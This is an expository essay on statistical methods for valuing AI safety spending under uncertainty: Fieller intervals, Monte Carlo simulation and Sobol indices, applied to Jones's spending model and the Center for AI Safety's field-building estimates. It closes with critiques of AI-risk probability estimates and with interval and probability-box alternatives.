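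Programmes are often easier to compare by cost per unit of benefit, such as dollars per life saved. For AI safety spending, the equivalent would be the cost of lowering the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. This puts the reduction in risk, the least certain quantity, in the denominator.

No formula can remove the problems caused by dividing by a quantity that might be zero. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that if the denominator is normally distributed, the ratio has no mean or variance. When the denominator is close to zero, tiny changes in it produce large changes in the ratio.

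The statistician Edgar Fieller's solution avoids the division. Let C be the estimated cost, D the estimated reduction in risk and k a candidate for the true cost per unit. If k is right, C − kD should be zero apart from estimation error. Fieller's 90% interval contains every k for which C − kD lies within 1.645 standard deviations of zero. With independent normal errors, the condition is

(C − kD)² ≤ 1.645² × (u_C² + k²u_D²)

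This is a quadratic inequality in k. Suppose C is $100 million with a standard deviation of $25 million, and D is one unit, meaning one in a million. The result depends on how precisely D is known:

| Standard deviation of D | 90% interval for D | Fieller's interval for cost per unit | First-order interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 units | 0.5 to 1.5 units | $52 million to $213 million | $36 million to $164 million |
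| 0.8 units | −0.3 to 2.3 units | above $37 million, or below −$310 million | −$38 million to $238 million |

In the first row, the programme clearly lowers the risk, and both methods give ordinary intervals. In the second, it might do nothing or raise the risk. The cost per unit of risk removed grows without limit as the reduction approaches zero, so Fieller's interval has no upper limit. The interval also includes negative values, for cases where the programme raises the risk, and excludes only values between −$310 million and $37 million.

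The first-order interval in the second row is misleading, although it looks more useful. It includes a cost of zero per unit, which would require either a free programme or an infinite reduction in risk, and it excludes the enormous costs that apply when the reduction is close to zero. Franz cites a theorem that any method that cannot produce unbounded intervals can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. Reporting the ratio only when its interval is bounded doesn't help, because those intervals can have an arbitrarily low chance of containing the true value.

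Health economists have faced this problem in clinical trials. *Confidence intervals for cost-effectiveness ratios* applies Fieller's theorem to the extra cost of a treatment divided by its extra effect. *On Parametric Confidence Intervals for the Cost-Effectiveness Ratio* proves that the interval is finite if the difference in effect is statistically significant and unbounded otherwise. The choice of method matters less when the denominator is far from zero. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) finds that Fieller's intervals can be more accurate for small samples but offer little advantage for large ones.

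In *Uncertainty of Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios*, Severens, De Boo and Konst (1999) simulated 10,000 trials from the data of a real one and compared Fieller's intervals with three kinds of bootstrap interval, which come from resampling the data. Their results were less favourable to Fieller's method, because both approaches were unsatisfactory when the difference in effect was about zero. This is a reason to stop reporting cost per unit when the effect may be zero. It doesn't refute the case for Fieller's method, since an interval can have the right statistical coverage and still be useless to someone deciding what to fund.

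The benefit-cost ratio, R, avoids the problem because it divides by cost, which is safely above zero. If the reduction in risk runs from −0.3 to 2.3 units and the other inputs stay at their medians, R runs from about −11 to 79, where a negative value means the programme does harm.

The running example would give a bounded interval for cost per unit, from about $0.6 million to $17.5 billion, but only because a lognormal f is always positive. The upper limit is therefore no reassurance to someone who thinks the programme might achieve nothing or backfire.

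### Whether simulation is needed

If a formula gives the whole distribution of R, random sampling seems unnecessary. A reader raised this point with Rethink Priorities after it released its tool for comparing causes, which drew 150,000 samples from each input distribution. The reader thought cost-effectiveness was essentially a product of several random quantities. They asked why the team didn't compute the exact distribution, by numerical integration if necessary, which would be more accurate and perhaps faster.

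The team replied that simulation was slower and noisier but let them build any kind of model. A direct approach, they said, "will work until it doesn't, and then it won't work at all". They expected to keep changing the model, and parts of it looked hard to solve directly, such as the time until extinction across periods with different levels of risk, with and without the project. The reader still thought a direct solution would be easier than the team suggested.

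A contractor who had helped build the tool said he had wondered the same thing while working on it. The team didn't have the capacity to write good numerical integration, so he wrote some in his spare time. Simplifying the distributions by formula was fairly easy, but numerical methods were much harder because arbitrary distributions produce many special cases. His code passed many tests, but he hadn't run the full model on it, since much of the tool assumed that every distribution was a set of samples.

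The reader was right about plain products. For the running example, a simulation would only approximate an answer that takes one line to work out. OIML recommends simulation for checking first-order results, but for a plain product it works better to check the simulation against the one-line calculation. A simulation that doesn't return roughly 0.19 to 6,200 probably has a mistake. The team was right about its own model, which was more than a product. OIML similarly notes that simulation is never exact but is valid for a much wider range of problems.

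The closed form, a formula that gives the answer directly, no longer works when benefits are added together. If the programme also made smaller AI disasters less likely, its total benefit would be the sum of two products. The logarithm of a sum doesn't split into separate terms, and a sum of lognormal quantities isn't lognormal. The sum's mean and variance still have simple formulas, but its percentiles don't. Shulman and Thornley's package, which covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, also adds benefits together. If one benefit is far larger than the others, an analyst can ignore the rest with little loss of accuracy.

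The lognormal formula works less well when caps affect more than a few cases. In the running example, p and f exceed 100% so rarely that capping them would hardly move the 90% interval, although it could matter more for the mean. But a reader who follows the AI Impacts survey would raise the median of p to 10%. With the same factor of 10 either way, p would then exceed 100% in 5% of cases, and the formula would no longer fairly describe that reader's beliefs.

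Negative values have no logarithm, so a programme that might backfire needs different treatment. One option is to model the harmful cases separately. Suppose the programme has a 10% chance of doing harm and otherwise follows the running example. The chance that R is below 1 is then 10% plus 90% of 13%, or about 22%. The 5th percentile of R now falls among the harmful cases, so finding it requires a second distribution for the size of the harm.

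When a model has a threshold, the first-order method can give a variance of zero even though the inputs are uncertain. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero until the product of his three inputs passes 1. If the central estimate of that product is 0.3, small changes in the inputs leave the best amount at zero, so every slope is zero and the calculated variance is too. A risk ten times higher would raise the product to 3 and justify spending, but the method leaves this out because it uses only the slopes at the central estimate.

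## The case for simulation

Monte Carlo simulation still works when a model does more than multiply its inputs, because it needs only a model that a computer can run. An analyst draws the inputs at random, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands or millions of times.

### How a Monte Carlo simulation works

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each input, and a correlation for any inputs that tend to move together.
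2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Put the values into the model and record the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then summarise the recorded results.

To make a draw, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 for each input and treats it as a percentile. In the running example, suppose it picks the 80th percentile of p (3.2%), the 30th percentile of f (0.0023%), the 60th percentile of V ($3.78 quadrillion) and the 45th percentile of C ($97 million). These values give an R of 29. The next draw might give 0.4 or 2,000. After 10,000 draws, the analyst sorts the results. The 500th from the bottom estimates the 5th percentile, the 9,500th estimates the 95th, and the share of results below 1 estimates the chance that costs exceed benefits.

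A second run with new random numbers would give slightly different answers. The standard error measures the typical size of this sampling error. For an average, it is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of draws:

standard error = s / √N

If a share q of draws meets a condition, the standard deviation s of that yes-or-no result is √(q(1 − q)). R is below 1 in about 13% of draws, so s is 0.34, and dividing by the square root of 10,000 draws gives a standard error of 0.34 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many draws. Estimates of percentiles far from the middle are less precise. With 10,000 draws, the 95th percentile of R would typically be off by about 7%. The mean of R converges much more slowly, because a few enormous draws make up most of it.

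The standard error covers only the noise from random sampling. If the distribution for f is a poor guess, the estimate will still rest on that guess after ten million draws, even though its standard error will be very small.

Latin hypercube sampling reduces the noise without extra draws. The computer cuts each input's distribution into as many equally likely slices as there will be draws, takes one value from each slice, and shuffles each input's values before combining them. Ten ordinary draws have a 35% chance of missing the top tenth of f, while a Latin hypercube sample of ten always includes exactly one value from it. The improvement is largest when the effects of the inputs add together, as they do for the logarithm of R, and smaller when the result depends on rare combinations, such as a high p together with a high f.

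### A programme that might do harm

Suppose the programme in the running example has a 10% chance of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it. This is plausible. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post points out that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making the problem worse.

A simulation needs one extra random number per draw. If the number is below 0.1, the computer makes f negative. The results are:

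| | No chance of harm | 10% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile of R | 0.19 | −34 |
| Median of R | 34 | 22 |
| 95th percentile of R | 6,200 | 5,300 |
| Mean of R | 5,100 | 4,100 |
| Chance that R is below 1 | 13% | 22% |

Readers can check these figures by hand. The programme does harm in 10% of draws, and half of those are worse than −34, because 34 is the median size of the effect. So 5% of all draws fall below −34, the 5th percentile. The best 5% of all draws are the best 5.6% of the draws without harm. On a normal curve, the cutoff for that 5.6% is 1.593 standard deviations above the middle, so the 95th percentile is 34 × e^(1.593 × 3.17), or about 5,300. The new mean is 90% of the old one minus 10% of it, so it falls by one fifth.

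The interval can hide the risk of harm, though. If the chance of harm were 4% instead of 10%, all the harmful draws would lie below the 5th percentile and the interval would start at about 0.02, as if the programme could at worst achieve nothing. An analyst who thinks a programme could backfire should therefore report the chance of harm separately.

The hand calculation is easy here because the harm has the same distribution as the benefit. If the harm had a different distribution, or if the chance of harm rose with p, the percentiles would be much harder to work out by hand, but the simulation would need only another line or two of code. Simulation can also easily handle the other cases that the formula couldn't, by replacing any p above 100% with 100% or adding a benefit from fewer small disasters before dividing by the cost. It can also let the programme succeed or fail at random in each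 draw, as Rethink Priorities did in 2023.

### Sobol indices

The product formula gave each input a share of the variance, with 78% for f. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, do the same for models without such a formula. The first-order index of an input is the share of the variance in the result that the input explains by itself:

S = variance of (average result for each value of the input) / variance of the result

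To estimate how much variance the input f explains alone, the computer runs the model twice with the same value of f and fresh draws of every other input. Over many such pairs, the covariance between the two results equals that variance. A second measure, the total index, also counts the variance that f produces in combination with other inputs. The computer estimates it by redrawing f and keeping the other inputs the same.

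For the logarithm of R, the first-order indices match the formula's shares, but for R itself they are very different. The relative variance of f is about 2,500 and that of R is about 23,000, so f alone explains only 11%. The first-order index of p is 0.03%, but its total index is 86%. Nearly all of the variance on the ordinary scale comes from the rare draws in which p and f are both very high, so it makes little sense to attribute that variance to one input or the other.

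An analyst can't use the log scale for a programme that might do harm, but can instead calculate the indices for whether R is below 1. With a 10% chance of harm, whether the programme backfires explains 40% of the variance in that yes-or-no answer, and f explains 28%. The overall chance of failing is 22%, so the variance of the answer is 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17. Harm raises the chance of failing from 13% to 100%, so it explains 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.87² = 0.068, which is 40% of 0.17. For a government that only needs to know whether the programme passes, learning whether it would backfire would be more useful than learning f.

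### Jones's model of national spending

The best-known simulation of AI safety spending is by Jones, whose break-even condition and ranges for effectiveness appeared earlier. His model calculates the share of GDP that a country should spend, rather than a benefit-cost ratio for a given programme.

A representative person with an income of 1 spends x on safety and consumes the rest for T years. At the end of that period, a catastrophe either kills everyone or never happens. The person picks x to maximise

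u(1 − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption, δ(x) is the risk that remains after spending x, β discounts the future at 1% a year, and V is now the value of the person's remaining life. Each further cut in consumption reduces satisfaction more than the last. At half the original consumption, an extra dollar adds four times as much satisfaction as it did at the original level.

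The remaining risk, rewritten from the exponential form that Jones uses, is

δ(x) = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(Tx)]

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Enough spending can eliminate a share φ of this risk, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. Returns diminish because spending a second year's GDP would eliminate the same fraction of a smaller remainder. The best level of spending, x, is where the consumption lost to one more dollar of spending is worth as much as the reduction in risk it buys.

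| Input | Baseline | Range of the uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀, risk without spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| φ, share of the risk that money can eliminate | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| ξ, fraction of that share eliminated by a year of GDP | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| T, years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

At the baseline values, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Spending this much would remove two-thirds of the risk that money can eliminate, lowering total risk from 1% to 0.67%. In the running example's terms, f would be about a third, or thousands of times the 0.01% assumed for a $100 million programme.

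For the simulation, Jones drew all five inputs independently 10 million times and found the best share for each draw. He also ran two variants. One gives some weight to a future generation as large as the present one, with each future life worth twice the remaining life of an average American today. The other raises the top of the range for δ₀ from 2% to 10%.

| | Baseline | With a future generation | Risk up to 10% |
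|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the best shares | 8.1% of GDP | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Draws in which the best share is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Draws in which it is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

With so many draws, sampling noise is negligible, under 0.02 percentage points for every figure in the table, so the main question is whether the ranges are reasonable. The 0 to 2% range for the risk excludes the median answer in both of the latest AI Impacts surveys. Even the higher-risk variant stops at 10%, the median in the newer survey. Judged by those surveys, Jones's ranges for the risk are low.

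In all but 1.8% of the baseline draws, the best amount to spend is either nothing or a large sum, at least 1% of GDP. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, attributes the zeros to cases where the risk is negligible or spending would be ineffective.

Jones reported the same simulation results in slides from August 2025, where he called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the version published as a book chapter, keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios, even with no weight on future generations.

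### Why the simulated mean is half the baseline estimate

The baseline inputs give a best share of 15.8%, but the mean over the draws is 8.1%. This happens because errors in the inputs don't cancel out. When an input rises above its baseline, the best share goes up by less than it goes down when the input falls by the same amount. Jones's results for one input at a time show the pattern:

| Input | Low value | High value | Average of the two best shares |
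|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 0%: spend nothing | 2%: spend 23.2% | 11.6% |
| Share that money can eliminate | 20%: spend 5.9% | 80%: spend 20.8% | 13.4% |
| Fraction eliminated by a year of GDP | 20%: spend 7.2% | 80%: spend 12.5% | 9.9% |
| Value of a life | $5 million: spend 8.3% | $15 million: spend 20.2% | 14.3% |

Every average is below 15.8%. The third row is the oddest, because the best share falls whether spending becomes less effective or more effective. Weak spending isn't worth much of a sacrifice, and when spending is powerful, a smaller amount is enough.

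Low values also reduce optimal spending more when they occur together. If money can eliminate only 20% of the risk, the country should still spend 5.9% of GDP, and if a year of GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable part, it should spend 7.2%. If both are true, the product in the break-even condition drops to 0.2 × 10 × 0.24 = 0.48, and the best share is zero. The average draw also puts the danger 12.5 years away rather than 10, and a longer wait lowers the best share per year.

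Each draw gives the best share for someone who already knows all the inputs. A government has to choose before it knows them, so it doesn't follow that the country should spend 8.1%.

Suppose AI is equally likely to pose no risk or a 2% risk, with everything else at Jones's baseline. A government that knew which was true would spend nothing in the first case and 23.2% of GDP in the second, an average of 11.6%. A government that doesn't know faces a 1% risk overall, and its spending removes half as much risk on average as it would in the second case. This is Jones's baseline problem, for which the best share is 15.8%, so spending 11.6% would be about a quarter too little.

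A similar calculation works for nearly all of Jones's inputs. The initial risk, the removable share and the value of a life multiply one another in the benefit, so with independent inputs only their means affect the best choice. Uncertainty about ξ does matter. If ξ is uniform from 0 to 100% and the danger is ten years away, the average fraction of removable risk left after spending x is 1 / (1 + 10x). With 0.6 years of GDP at stake, as in the break-even condition, the best share satisfies

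1 / (1 − x)² = 0.6 × 10 / (1 + 10x)²

and x comes to about 12%. The answer ranges from about 14% if the danger is five years away to 8% if it is twenty, with an average of about 11%. So uncertainty about how well spending works is a real reason to spend less than 15.8%, but it doesn't bring the figure down to 8.1%. The rest of the gap comes from averaging choices that assume knowledge nobody has.

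The 33.1% is the chance, under these distributions, that spending will turn out not to have been worthwhile, not the chance that the right decision today is to spend nothing.

### Objections to Jones's estimates

The commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post who mentioned harmful safety work also asked about the weakest point of Jones's model: how much risk reduction does each dollar buy? Jones has to assume this, and the assumption matters enormously. His rough calculation, which he gives before the full model, is

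effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The result is the ratio of safety spending to consumption, and 180 is the value of a life divided by annual consumption per person. An effectiveness of 0.01 means that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. In the full model's baseline, effectiveness is 0.275, more than 27 times as high. This is the main reason this method suggests spending under 2% of GDP and the full model nearly 16%. Little evidence favours either value of effectiveness.

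The rough calculation also leaves out concern for other people. Foreign aid is one way to measure that concern, because it shows how much governments will spend to save strangers' lives. Calibrating the calculation to aid budgets raises the result from 1.8% to about 4%, since safety work that prevents extinction would protect everyone on Earth. Aid budgets are an imperfect measure because diplomacy and trade also affect them.

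In the published comment *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) questions whether people would really pay this much to avoid extinction. The test case is asteroid defence, which, like AI safety, protects everyone and not just the country that pays. Chevalier estimates that US programmes since 2015 have halved the risk from dangerous asteroids. Over ten years, that lowers the chance of an impact that wipes out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000, at a cost of about $3 billion. Across 340 million people, the spending implies a value of roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a danger ten years away.

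Chevalier calls the halving a back-of-the-envelope guess. If the programmes had removed only a tenth of the risk, the implied value would be about $3.7 million per life. Chevalier also accepts that what governments spend isn't good evidence of what they ought to spend, because the public may find such small probabilities hard to judge. The comparison is still a useful stress test. At $0.75 million per life, the median ratio in the running example would fall from 34 to about 2.6, and the chance of a ratio below 1 would rise from 13% to 38%.

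Chevalier also doubts that each country would pay its share. If the United States paid to make AI safer, other countries would benefit for free, and some might take more risks to catch up. This uncertainty is structural, because Jones's model has only one decision-maker.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari questions the structure of Jones's model. It treats safety spending as separate from the pace of AI development, but most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. Total investment in AI was then about 1% of US GDP, so spending 8% of GDP on safety would have meant spending eight times as much on safety as on AI itself. It is hard to see what the money would be used for, other than paying companies to slow down. The model also requires a single decision at the start, whereas a government could spend a modest amount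 now and adjust as it learned more.

Lashkari also suggests allowing for aversion to ambiguity. A cautious government would choose the level of spending that gives the best result under the worst probability it considers plausible, rather than averaging over the possible probabilities. The right amount then depends on what the government is unsure about. If it is unsure only about the size of the risk, the worst case in Jones's range is 2%, and the country should spend 23.2% of GDP. If it is unsure whether money can reduce the risk at all, the worst case is that it can't, and the country should spend nothing. Both are in doubt, so the rule gives little guidance on how much to spend.

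Gilson quotes Jones as saying that he can't give the exact right number but that it is far larger than current spending. The simulation supports the second claim if money can reduce the risk about as much as he assumes.

### The Center for AI Safety's field-building models

A more practical approach is to simulate something closer to what a programme produces. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published models of field-building, which means drawing people into AI safety research. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures the benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is the study of how AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. For each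 participant, the model calculates

research years = role × ability × ∫ (time × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

over a 60-year career, with and without the programme. The difference is the benefit. The role weights are 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor and 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student.

In the simplest example, $100,000 reaches 100 researchers, and each becomes 1% likely to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Over 60 years, each produces an extra 0.6 research years on average, so the total is 60 research years, or 600 per $1 million. The full models add discounting and realistic careers. They also draw the hours of staff time, which affect the programme's cost through labour costs, from a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that allows only positive values.

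The results below combine this analysis with its companion, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*:

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans (hidden flaws planted in AI systems) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
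| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The scientist can gain 84 research years in one year because, in the model, the scientist is assumed to have ten times the average ability and to work on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness.

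The published results are expected values without numerical intervals, although the models contain random inputs. This is a serious omission because, according to the professional analysis, switching between two plausible views about the relevance of different topics could change the final impact by more than a factor of 1,000, which makes uncertainty about staff hours trivial by comparison. The analysis examines relevance in a separate plot, much as a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis would.

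Discounting also has a large effect on the estimates. The models assume that research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, because early work can shape a young field. This discount, lower productivity early in a career and the chance of leaving AI together cut the estimates for professional programmes by a factor of about 14. The cut is larger for student programmes, at a factor of 20 to 70, because most of the students' research lies years ahead. The discount rate barely affects the ranking among the professional programmes, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the absolute figures.

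The social event shows why a simulation can be useful even when the inputs are guesses. Only about half of its small budget is available for variable costs. If labour costs are higher than expected, there may be no money left to support participants, in which case the benefit is zero. A first-order formula at the central estimate would miss this. Socials also scale poorly, so the event's huge ratio doesn't mean that spending $1 million on them would produce 29,000 research years. For a large budget, the analysis recommends running several kinds of programme.

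The two analyses present their models as a first attempt. Most of the inputs were quick estimates by practitioners or the Center's staff, later adjusted for consistency. The models leave out threshold effects and interactions between programmes. Publishing the code made some checks possible. One reader of the student analysis found that every ability setting in the files was 1 and asked where the funded PhD student's tenfold ability came from.

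A participant in a discussion of *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp Arb Research*, which covers a programme for new researchers, used the same measure. They assumed that each new researcher costs $30,000 and contributes ten research years. That gives 333 research years per $1 million, close to the Center's figure for undergraduate stipends. But the participant discounted the ten years only nominally. At the Center's rate of 20% a year, ten consecutive years of work are worth about 4.5, which lowers the result to roughly 150.

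These models do not estimate R because they measure benefits in research years rather than money. Converting research years to money requires an estimate of how much risk each one removes. At the rate for the talented scientist, a research year costs about $6,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, a research year pays for itself if it averts 0.0006 deaths on average, or one death for every 1,700 research years. The models make the cost of research easier to estimate, but they provide no evidence on whether research averts that many deaths.

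## The case against putting distributions on these inputs

Somebody has to choose distributions for p and f before a simulation can draw values from them. Sceptics think that nobody knows enough about AI catastrophe to make this choice, and that careful arithmetic afterwards only makes a guess look like a finding.

### Whether any method supports a value of p

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes this case at length. It argues that past cases, theory and judgement, the three things a forecaster can appeal to, all fail to support a probability of human extinction from AI. It objects to governments relying on such forecasts, because a government should be able to justify a policy to the people it burdens. It doesn't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts for their own decisions.

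Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Their estimate might vary by 20% depending on the set they choose, which is good enough for insurance. For AI risk, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. None of these is relevant to whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

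Astronomers can use theory to extrapolate from the thousands of small asteroid impacts they have observed to the frequency of large ones, because size and frequency are related in a regular way. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

The only remaining basis for these distributions is judgement, and people's judgements disagree. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, the median was 0.38% and the lowest quarter of answers was close to zero. Few participants changed their minds, despite spending months trying to persuade one another.

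The essay argues that a track record can't show whose forecasts of rare events to trust. Its example compares a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. The number is this large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough, and if those questions were all about events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A habit of overestimating rare events is therefore detectable, at least in principle. A better objection to relying on track records is that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

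The essay also gives reasons to suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The essay describes the reasons the numbers might be too low as less persuasive and sets them aside, on the grounds that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI.

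That burden should be lighter for a $100 million research programme, which restricts nobody. But the essay's argument applies more strongly to f than to p, because there is less evidence for f.

Another problem, raised by one reader of the essay, is that companies make their AI systems controllable as a normal part of selling them, so it's hard to say what "the risk without mitigation" would mean. The formula for R avoids most of this problem because p is the chance of catastrophe without one particular programme, while everyone else's safety work continues, which is clearly defined but still hard to estimate.

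### Dividing the same ignorance in different ways

Analysts often try to make p easier to estimate by breaking it into steps. *What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity has four layers of protection. AI might never become extremely powerful, humanity might ban the research, powerful AI might have goals that leave us unharmed, or people might detect and disable the dangerous systems. Catastrophe happens only if all four layers fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

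Grossi then changes how the model divides the possibilities, while still assuming total ignorance about each one. Suppose half of the methods of oversight use AI to watch AI. They work only if the watching AI has safe goals, but oversight matters only when the goals have turned out unsafe, so these methods fail when they are needed. Oversight then has a 25% chance of success instead of 50%, and the risk rises to 9.4%. The model might also omit some ways of surviving, and adding those lowers the risk. The last column below applies each result to the running example, with f, V and C at their medians.

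| Structure of the model | Chance of catastrophe | R |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers | 6.25% | 210 |
| Half of oversight methods need safe AI | 9.4% | 320 |
| A third need safe AI, and a third need a ban | 10.4% | 350 |
| Four layers and one unknown layer | 3.1% | 110 |
| Four layers and four unknown layers | 0.39% | 13 |

The highest risk is 27 times the lowest, even though every row reflects the same knowledge about AI. Grossi concludes that p probably has no defensible value or range independent of what one assumes about the unknown layers. He draws on the economists Knight and Keynes, who distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't.

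The table is better evidence against treating ignorance as a 50% chance than against probabilities in general. Grossi accepts that this principle is controversial. The original authors could also reply that their 50% for oversight already assumed unsafe AI, so it didn't need to be reduced again.

His other concern is harder to answer because it involves the effects of acting on the estimate. A failed attempt to ban powerful AI might cut off funding for research, leaving people with outdated methods of control when such a system arrived anyway. The attempt would then have increased the risk, which would make f negative in the formula for R.

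### What a distribution adds and what a model leaves out

Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, asked an email list of risk analysts what they could say about the product of two quantities if all they knew was that one lay between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied multiplied the endpoints and got a range of 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third preferred a probabilistic approach, mostly a simulation that treated every value in each range as equally likely. That simulation gives the same limits but makes a product near the middle much more likely than one near either end, which nothing in the question justifies.

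The same thing happens with f. If its limits are 0.0001% and 1%, a uniform distribution between them has a median of about 0.5%, fifty times the lognormal median of 0.01%. With the other inputs at their medians, the median of R would rise from 34 to about 1,700. Either distribution can seem neutral, since the uniform spreads belief evenly over the range and the lognormal is symmetrical on a log scale.

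Ferson's objection assumes that probability is a frequency, and he concedes that most theorists disagree. If probability instead measures a person's belief, a lognormal curve for f can be an honest report of what an analyst thinks. Ferson answers that public decisions about health and the environment shouldn't mix an analyst's beliefs with evidence, though he accepts such beliefs in secondary "what if" calculations. But an AI catastrophe can happen at most once and so has no frequency, which means a strict frequentist couldn't estimate p at all.

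The model may also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument,

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. This adjustment barely changes an estimate of 1%, so it matters mainly to people who claim the risk is negligible.

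The 13% chance that R is below 1 has the same limitation, because it assumes the formula is right. If there is a 20% chance that the formula is wrong, and nobody can say what R would be in that case, the chance that R is below 1 is somewhere between 10% and 30%.

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 model of AI catastrophe multiplies the probabilities of six steps but leaves out the timing and order of events. A later reworking turned the steps into a race between catastrophe from AI that escapes human control, other disasters, and a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The dates came from a 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. The median respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, so a model that used only the medians would always have the solution arrive too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected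 the solution first. Allowing either to come first cut the estimated risk from 9.8% to 6.7%.

Part of that reduction comes from runs in which nuclear war or a totalitarian takeover came first. In the race, alignment is also a single event that removes the whole risk. The same cut would lower the median of R in the running example from 34 to 23, a small change compared with the factor of 100 on f. Timing probably matters more for f, because research that finishes after the danger arrives removes none of the risk.

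### Carrying ranges through by their endpoints

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from a Georgetown University research centre, has a section headed "Probability Is Not the Only Option". Interval arithmetic is the simplest alternative. The analyst gives each input a lowest and a highest value and works out the lowest and highest possible results. If the 90% intervals in the running example are taken as limits,

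lowest R = 0.001 × 0.000001 × $1.7 quadrillion / $150 million ≈ 0.011

highest R = 0.1 × 0.01 × $6.8 quadrillion / $67 million ≈ 100,000

The range covers a factor of about 9 million. The lognormal interval of 0.19 to 6,200, which comes from the same four ranges, covers a factor of about 33,000.

The intervals differ because the lognormal calculation assumes that errors in the four inputs are independent and so partly cancel, which gives a factor of 183 either way. Endpoint arithmetic allows all four inputs to be at their worst together, which gives a factor of 3,000 either way. An analyst who has no grounds for assuming independence can't justify the narrower interval.

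R could fall outside even the wide range. Each input has a 10% chance of lying outside its 90% interval, so the chance that at least one does could be as high as 40%. Without assumptions about the shape of the distributions or how the inputs depend on each other, the analyst can say only that R has at least a 60% chance of lying between 0.011 and 100,000.

### Probability boxes

Endpoint arithmetic discards everything an analyst knows about the middle of a distribution, but a probability box keeps some of that information. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) defines the box as a pair of curves giving the lowest and highest possible chances that a quantity is below each value. Any distribution that fits between the curves could be the true one. The box is an ordinary distribution if the curves coincide, and a plain interval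 if the analyst knows only the quantity's limits.

Suppose an analyst accepts the lognormal shape and spread of f but can say only that its median is between 0.001% and 0.1%. The analyst does the usual calculation twice:

| | Median of f is 0.001% | Median of f is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile of R | 0.019 | 1.9 |
| Median of R | 3.4 | 340 |
| 95th percentile of R | 620 | 62,000 |
| Chance that R is below 1 | 35% | 3% |

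The estimated probability that the programme fails the test is now between 3% and 35%. A reader can see from this range how much of the doubt comes from the analyst not knowing where to put the median.

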